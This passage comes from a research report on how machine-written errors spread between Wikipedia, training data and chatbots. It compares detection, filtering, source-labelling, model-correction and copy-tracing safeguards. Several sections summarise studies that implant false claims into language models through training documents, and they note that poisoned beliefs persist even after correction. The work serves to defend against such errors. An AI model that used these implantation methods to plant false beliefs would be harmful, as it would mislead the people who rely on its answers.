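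4. The training file contains "The Corrow footbridge opened in 1887", with nothing to distinguish it from the sentences around it.

Markup is normally removed from Wikipedia articles before models are trained on them. Wikimedia publishes a cleaned dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, with four fields for each article: an ID number, a web address, a title and the text. According to the dataset's description, the cleaning removes markup and unwanted sections such as references. The Allen Institute also removed the markup from the articles it used for its Olmo 3 models. According to Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing, chatbots write wikitext, the site's markup language, so badly partly because their training data did not preserve it.

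| Mark | In the standard dump | In the cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in an edit summary | Only if it belongs to the latest edit | No |
| Edit tag | No, in a separate file | No |
| Warning banner | Yes, as code | No |
| Tracking tag in a footnote's link | Yes | No |
| Placeholder code that a chatbot left in a sentence | Yes | Often |
| Watermark | Yes, unless editing has destroyed it | Yes, but testing for it requires the key |

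The marks most likely to survive are those in the prose itself. One is the garbled code that ChatGPT sometimes leaves where a link should be, which any developer can search for. Another is a watermark, such as the one Google puts in Gemini's text. Google could in principle use its key to keep that text out of its own training data, but other developers can't check for the watermark without Google's help.

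Developers could also read the banners before deleting them. A script that already processes every template could skip articles with an AI warning, or save the warning in an extra field. This would take little extra work, but it would discard or label whole articles because of a paragraph or two. Edit tags are more precise but harder to use, because a developer would have to search the article's history to find which words from a tagged edit remain.

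### Are partial labels worth having?

The main objection to voluntary labels is that only honest people will use them. Wikipedia's ban makes this worse, because labelling text as machine-written can mean admitting to breaking the rules. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, other editors needn't identify a specific error before acting on such text. Ahamed and colleagues cite research in which disclosing AI use reduced people's trust even when the content was accurate.

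Labels may therefore identify the less harmful machine-written text. Suppose a dump has a million paragraphs, of which 50,000 are machine-written, and editors have labeled 30% of those. Suppose 5% of the labeled paragraphs contain an error, compared with 10% of the unlabeled machine-written ones, because people who disclose are more careful. A developer who removes all the labeled paragraphs gets rid of 750 with errors, about 18% of the machine-written paragraphs that have them, and loses 14,250 sound ones. About 3.6% of the remaining paragraphs are still machine-written, so it would be a mistake to treat all unlabeled text as human-written.

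Ahamed and colleagues concede that many edits will go untagged but argue that partial tagging would still provide data on how people use AI and might normalize disclosure. Labeled edits would help researchers estimate how much machine-written text AI detectors miss. If a detector flagged 700 of 1,000 labeled edits, 70% would be a reasonable first estimate of its detection rate, although people who hide their use of AI may also disguise the text. Labels also make cleanup easier, as they did with the image tool on Wikimedia Commons.

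The proposal's case against a ban is weaker. Ahamed and colleagues call a ban impossible to enforce, but their account of the debate seems to predate the March ban, as Bayer (2026) points out in *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement*. Ahamed and colleagues also support their claim that AI use is hard to detect with a 2020 paper, which predates today's chatbots and detectors. One commenter on Bayer's review compared the ban to Wikipedia's rule against undisclosed paid editing, which editors also can't fully enforce but still consider worth having.

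Labels are more likely to work for uses that Wikipedia permits, such as translation, because editors have less to lose by disclosing those uses. Labels would work better if software added them automatically. MediaWiki already tags edits made with its own translation tool, but it can't do the same for text that an editor copies from a separate chatbot.

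## Which safeguards stop errors from becoming entrenched?

Many people who add machine-written text won't label it, so editors and developers also need safeguards for text of unknown origin. They can act when someone adds a claim, a website supplies a bad source for it, an editor checks it, a developer trains a model on it, or a chatbot uses it in an answer.

We can roughly compare these safeguards using the earlier model of the stock of errors. With 100 new errors per period, a removal rate of 0.25 and a copying rate of 0.15, the stock settles at 1,000. Cutting new errors by a fifth lowers it to 800, cutting the copying rate by a fifth lowers it to about 770, and raising the removal rate by a fifth lowers it to about 670. In this example, raising the removal rate through better checking reduces the stock most for the same proportional change, though it may also be the hardest to achieve.

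### At entry: alerts, training and removal

Bans and bot approval set the rules for what people may add. Wiki Education went further with the participants in its own programs. After auditing their earlier articles in the summer of 2025, it began running their edits through the AI detector Pangram almost as soon as they saved them, including edits to practice pages and drafts. It also wrote a training module on where chatbots are useful and where they aren't. When Pangram flags a passage, the following happens:

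1. The course software emails the participant and opens a ticket for Wiki Education's staff.
2. If the passage is in a live article, somebody removes it. This may be the participant, the instructor, another Wikipedia editor or a staff member.
3. The passage can return if its claims pass a check against their sources. In 2026, staff asked participants to quote the paragraph in the source behind each claim.

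In the second half of 2025, Pangram produced 1,406 alerts, only 314 of them for live articles. Most of the others came from early exercises, so many participants got a warning before they had published anything. Wiki Education supported 6,357 new editors that fall. It had expected about 25% of participants to add chatbot text to articles, but about 5% had an alert for a live article.

The 25% comes from extending the trend of earlier terms, not from a control group. The rise might have slowed anyway, for instance because universities tightened their own rules. Pangram both triggered the alerts and measured the result, so a student who responded to a warning by disguising the next chatbot paragraph would count as a success. A fairer test would send alerts to a random half of the classes, run Pangram silently on the rest, and check a sample of footnotes from both groups. Still, the alerts probably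 had some effect, because the gap is large and appeared in the first term they were used.

In Wiki Education's mid-2026 follow-up, the flagged share of student content was still down, at just over 10%. That figure includes drafts and measures text instead of people, so it doesn't mean the 5% had doubled. Among instructors who received alerts and answered a survey, 87% found the alerts at least somewhat useful.

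The main drawback is the staff time needed to deal with each flag. Wiki Education turned off the emails for bibliographies and outlines because Pangram wrongly flagged too many of them. The approach also depends on participants having an instructor and a reason to answer emails. Wiki Education would like a similar system for all Wikipedia edits, but the stranger who pastes in a paragraph about the Corrow bridge may never read the warning.

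### At the source: removing machine-written news sites

In November 2026, Wikimédia France and the news outlet Next announced a partnership to remove French Wikipedia's references to machine-written news sites and block such sources in future. Volunteers are doing the work, and their target for December is 31 sites in 31 days, according to LaLIST. The campaign has only just begun, so there are no results yet.

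The target of 31 sites is small compared with the problem. French Wikipedia's 30,000 references to the 2,187 sites come to about 14 per site, so 31 average sites would account for only about 430. Volunteers could remove many more references by starting with the most cited sites, but at one site a day they would need six years to get through all 2,187.

Blocking should therefore matter more than the cleanup, because one decision can prevent every later citation of a site. But an owner can move the same text to a new address. According to Truong, Next still receives dozens of new reports every week.

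Volunteers who remove a reference must also decide what to do with the claim it supported. If they delete only the footnote, the next editor may cite a copy of the article instead. Deleting the claim as well avoids this but loses some true statements. Finding an independent source is best but takes the longest.

Companies that run AI search could use the same list. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, who found that about 16% of the sources cited by four such services were AI-generated. Blocking known sites would keep some of these pages out of answers, but it would not block an article by a human journalist who had copied from one of them.

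### At checking: comparing a claim with its source

Language models can help editors find errors, including those that other models introduced. The simplest tools look for missing footnotes. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) presents an open-source system for finding sentences that need a citation, tested on the ten language editions with the most active users. In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) tested the same task in 18 languages. Small models trained for the task did much better than large ones that were only given instructions, which helps small editions that can't afford to run large models. But most of the chatbot text in Wiki Education's audit had footnotes that didn't support it.

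SIDE, an early system built largely by researchers at Meta, looks for that fault. Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, describe how it works:

1. SIDE takes a claim and the web page that Wikipedia cites for it, and divides the page into passages.
2. A model scores how well each passage supports the claim. The page gets the score of its best passage.
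3. SIDE searches a collection of 134 million web pages for other possible sources and scores them in the same way.
4. If another page scores higher than the cited one, SIDE suggests it as a replacement.

To test SIDE's scoring, the researchers mixed citations that editors had marked as failing verification with citations from Wikipedia's best articles. When SIDE flagged only the lowest-scoring citations, about 90% of its flags were right, but it found only 15% of the citations that had failed verification. To find more, an editor would have to accept more false alarms.

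Checkers can miss evidence when they see only part of a source. The researchers re-examined 136 citations in which paid online workers had found no evidence for the claim after seeing only the passage that SIDE considered most relevant. The full source supported all of the claim in 30% of these citations, part of it in 18%, and none of it in 41%. In the rest, the evidence was behind a paywall or in something the software hadn't captured, such as a video.

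SIDE also did fairly well in a small trial, in which 43 Wikipedia editors made 106 judgments comparing citations without knowing which ones SIDE had suggested. For claims that SIDE rated as badly supported, they chose the existing citation 16% of the time and SIDE's first suggestion 26% of the time.

SIDE is no longer current, but two of its limits still matter. It could check only web pages, so it couldn't have opened the county history cited for the Corrow date. Its method of finding replacement sources could also make circular sourcing worse. SIDE searched a web collection from 2019, before ChatGPT, but on today's web the page that best matches a false claim may well be a copy of that claim, and a tool like SIDE would recommend it.

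Newer tools check sentences in smaller parts. *RefVerifier* (2026), built for scientific manuscripts, uses a recent OpenAI model to separate the parts of a sentence that rest on different citations. If a sentence gives one system's accuracy and another's speed, each with its own footnote, the tool checks each claim only against its own source. It also allows for cautious wording such as "may indicate". Both steps should reduce false alarms on Wikipedia too, where a footnote often covers only part of a sentence.

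### At checking: comparing articles with each other

A contradiction between two articles shows that at least one of them is wrong or unclear, even if neither has a footnote. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built CLAIRE to search for such contradictions, and *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* uses it to estimate that at least 3.3% of English Wikipedia's facts conflict with another fact. CLAIRE alternates between searching and reasoning. If it finds two people with the same name, for instance, it looks up how they differ before deciding whether the articles conflict. It then scores each fact and shows an editor the evidence.

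CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of the flags, so nearly half were false alarms. On a harder set of facts, its AUROC was 75.1%, which means that, given one contradicted fact and one consistent fact, it would rate the contradicted one as more suspicious about three times in four.

CLAIRE is still accurate enough to help a person find contradictions. Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes checking one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes checking another with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pages.

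More than half of the contradictions in the researchers' dataset were conflicting numbers, and 42% of those differed by only one, often in a date. People easily overlook such errors. For Corrow, CLAIRE would help if an article about the county's bridges still gave 1897, but it wouldn't determine which year was right.

Volunteers would also lack the time to review every flag. The researchers' figures imply that English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion separate facts. If CLAIRE flagged the same share as in the sample, editors would have about 150 million flags to review. At two minutes each, that is five million hours of work. It would make sense to begin with new edits and widely read articles, where a correction can prevent the most copying.

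### At training: which version of Wikipedia?

Developers can avoid most chatbot text in Wikipedia by using a dump from before ChatGPT's release or shortly after it, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. This is easy, but it leaves out everything editors have added or corrected since. Old dumps also contain errors that were fixed later, and one from 2012 would still give "Brazilian aardvark" as a name for the coati.

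A developer could leave out recent changes by using only sentences that were in an article a month ago and are still there now. Using last month's version wouldn't help much, because it would contain errors that were new then. Wikipedia's page histories make this filtering possible, though processing them takes more work than downloading the current text.

In the earlier example with two kinds of error, there were at any moment 100 errors that editors would soon remove and 200 that they would hardly ever remove. Leaving out everything less than one period old would cut the first group to 10 but the second only to 190. The hoax data suggest that a short wait gets most of the benefit, since editors caught most hoaxes within a day and few after that. The Corrow date lasted more than a year, so a short wait would not exclude it.

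German Wikipedia marks versions that an experienced editor has reviewed, and a developer could train only on those. But reviewers mainly look for obvious vandalism and don't normally open the sources, so a well-written sentence with a false footnote could still get through. The case for older dumps, waiting periods and reviewed versions rests on this kind of reasoning, not on experiments that measured errors in the resulting models.

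Filtering has some experimental support. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig et al., 2025) reports that a model trained only on the web pages a classifier rated highest for quality scored 37.8% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model trained without this extra filter scored 35.2%, a difference that could be chance. Such filters also rate each page as a whole, so they are unlikely to remove a decent newspaper article because of one wrong date.

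### Labelling sources during training

Gao and colleagues studied a way to tell a model where each document comes from. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", in front of every document. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Developers usually have the addresses already, so this takes little extra effort.

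A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average across ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. On TruthfulQA, it scored 38.5%, 3.3 points more than an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. But the ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8%, and the researchers trained each model only once, so this is weak evidence that labels make models more truthful.

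The researchers concluded that the labels mainly group documents from the same source, because the method still worked when they replaced the addresses with meaningless codes. The labels may therefore not work by teaching models which sites to trust. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels speed up training and that broad categories make no noticeable difference.

Evidence on whether models trust some sources more than others is mixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argued that models may learn to rely more on sources that are usually right. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents that supported a false claim and varied how credible the documents looked. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference to how well the model learned it. The two results are compatible, because a famous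 name inside a document isn't the same as a label the model has seen on thousands of accurate pages.

A more basic problem for errors in Wikipedia is that the label "en.wikipedia.org" would cover both the chatbot's sentence about Corrow and the accurate sentences around it. Labeling each paragraph separately, based on edit tags or watermarks, would avoid this, but most machine-written paragraphs have neither.

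### Correcting a model that has already learned an error

Deleting a false statement from the training data doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then continued training on text that didn't mention the affected countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 of 165 before this extra training to 146 after it.

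Training on true statements worked better, but in one experiment the correction did not carry over to an indirect test. The models had first learned from text in which false statements about capitals replaced the true ones. After the correction, they preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. The researchers then tested them with a game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cities, based on the model's yes-or-no answers. The program picked the right city only 10.8% of the time with the corrected models, slightly worse than guessing, and 88.4% of the time with models that had the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals.

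The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. After correction, those models scored 82.7% in the game. That mix is closer to what happens with well-known facts, which many accurate pages repeat. The Corrow date is more like the harder case, because almost every page that mentions it is wrong. These were small experiments with three runs each, so they don't show how a leading chatbot would respond.

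A correction can also miss part of a false story. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts in which people falsely claimed that police had arrested 183 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The real figure was 183 people facing police action. The model later generated the claim that police had arrested people for arson in 15 of 36 answers, but only seven of those answers included the number 183. A developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed the other eight.

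Developers can try to correct a model by changing the particular weights that hold a fact, but Slocum and colleagues found that this rarely changed how the model used the fact in other tasks. Training on 40,000 machine-written documents about a claim worked much better. The model then used the claim in related tasks and often defended it when challenged. The researchers implanted false claims, but the method should also work for true ones. Writing the documents cost $16 to $80 per claim, and plausible claims needed far fewer different documents. A company could afford this to correct an important medical error, but probably wouldn't do it for errors about thousands of village bridges.

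*WikiBigEdit* (2025) tested corrections on a larger scale, with 500,000 questions based on six months of real changes to Wikidata. Methods that edit individual facts performed poorly with so many updates. Retrieval could do better, and so could further training combined with merging the old and new models. For most errors in a reference work, the practical remedy is therefore to correct the page and have the chatbot retrieve it.

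### At answering: tracing copies to one origin

A chatbot that looks up the Corrow date may find an article, a travel page and a newspaper that agree. It should count them as one source, but chatbots often don't present their evidence that way. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness check. A third cited several web pages that traced back to the same original evidence.

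In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how much copies of a report influence a model. They gave several models false claims about invented people, so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. With one news report, Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims. With three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 90%. For the smaller Llama 3.2, the share rose from 6% to 71%. Adding a note that all the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model.

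A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 76% of the false claims without that note and none with it. So some models can discount copied reports if the software identifies them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models need information about where evidence comes from and how sources depend on each other. It also found that models more readily adopt errors they already find plausible. A model that learned 1887 in training may therefore be especially quick to accept a web page that repeats it.

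Researchers worked on this problem well before chatbots. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes detecting copying by comparing the values that websites share. If two sites give the same wrong dates for ten bridges, one has probably copied the other, because independent mistakes would rarely match. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) warns that copying is harder to trace when it passes through intermediate sites or starts from a common source. Comparing values also requires many shared values, but the pages about Corrow may share only one.

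Metales and colleagues compared the text of reports instead, and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. They tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%. The share fell to 14% when a language model had rewritten the copies, and to 34% when the rewrites also included invented details. The method also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

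Ordinary text comparison found none of the rewritten copies. To catch them, the researchers counted the names in the later report that were missing from the earlier one, since an independent reporter usually mentions new people and places. This worked well on machine rewrites but recognized only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source. A travel page and a newspaper article that share one date with Wikipedia would probably look independent to this test. Comparing each page's publication date with Wikipedia's page history might work better here.

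Developers can also train a chatbot to cite better evidence. Zhao and colleagues built a small model that grades answers from 1 to 7, partly on whether an answer's sources are independent and whether the answer deals openly with disagreements. It gave exactly the right grade 83.9% of the time on their test set. They then used its grades to train another model to write answers from the same search results. According to a separate judge, the average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The grades measure how well an answer uses its sources, so an answer that repeats a source's error could still get a high grade.

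### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Tested or proposed? | Main cost | Would it stop the Corrow date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, training and removal | Tested in Wiki Education's programs, without a control group | Staff time | Probably, if the editor was in such a program and the detector flagged the paragraph |
| Removing and blocking machine-written news sites | In use since December 2026, no results yet | Volunteers' time; some true claims lose their source | No; it could block the travel page but not the newspaper |
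| Comparing claims with their sources | SIDE tested on Wikipedia citations and with 43 editors | Someone has to read each flagged source | Only if the software can read the county history; the newspaper would pass |
| Searching for contradictions | CLAIRE tested with eight editors | Nearly half of flags were false alarms | Only while another article gives a different year |
| Older dumps | Used for Olmo 3; effect on errors untested | No recent facts | Yes, if the dump is older than the edit |
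| Waiting periods or reviewed versions | Proposed | Recent changes arrive late | No, because the sentence survived |
| Filtering training text | Tested for general quality | Some good text is lost | Perhaps in the article, but not in the newspaper |
| Source labels in training | Tested for learning speed and general scores, not for planted errors | Very little | No; the sentence would carry Wikipedia's label |
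| Correcting a trained model | Tested in small experiments | Possibly thousands of documents per fact | Yes in direct answers, if someone reports the error |
| Tracing copies to one origin | Tested on news reports | Some true claims are rejected | Probably not, because the pages share only one fact |
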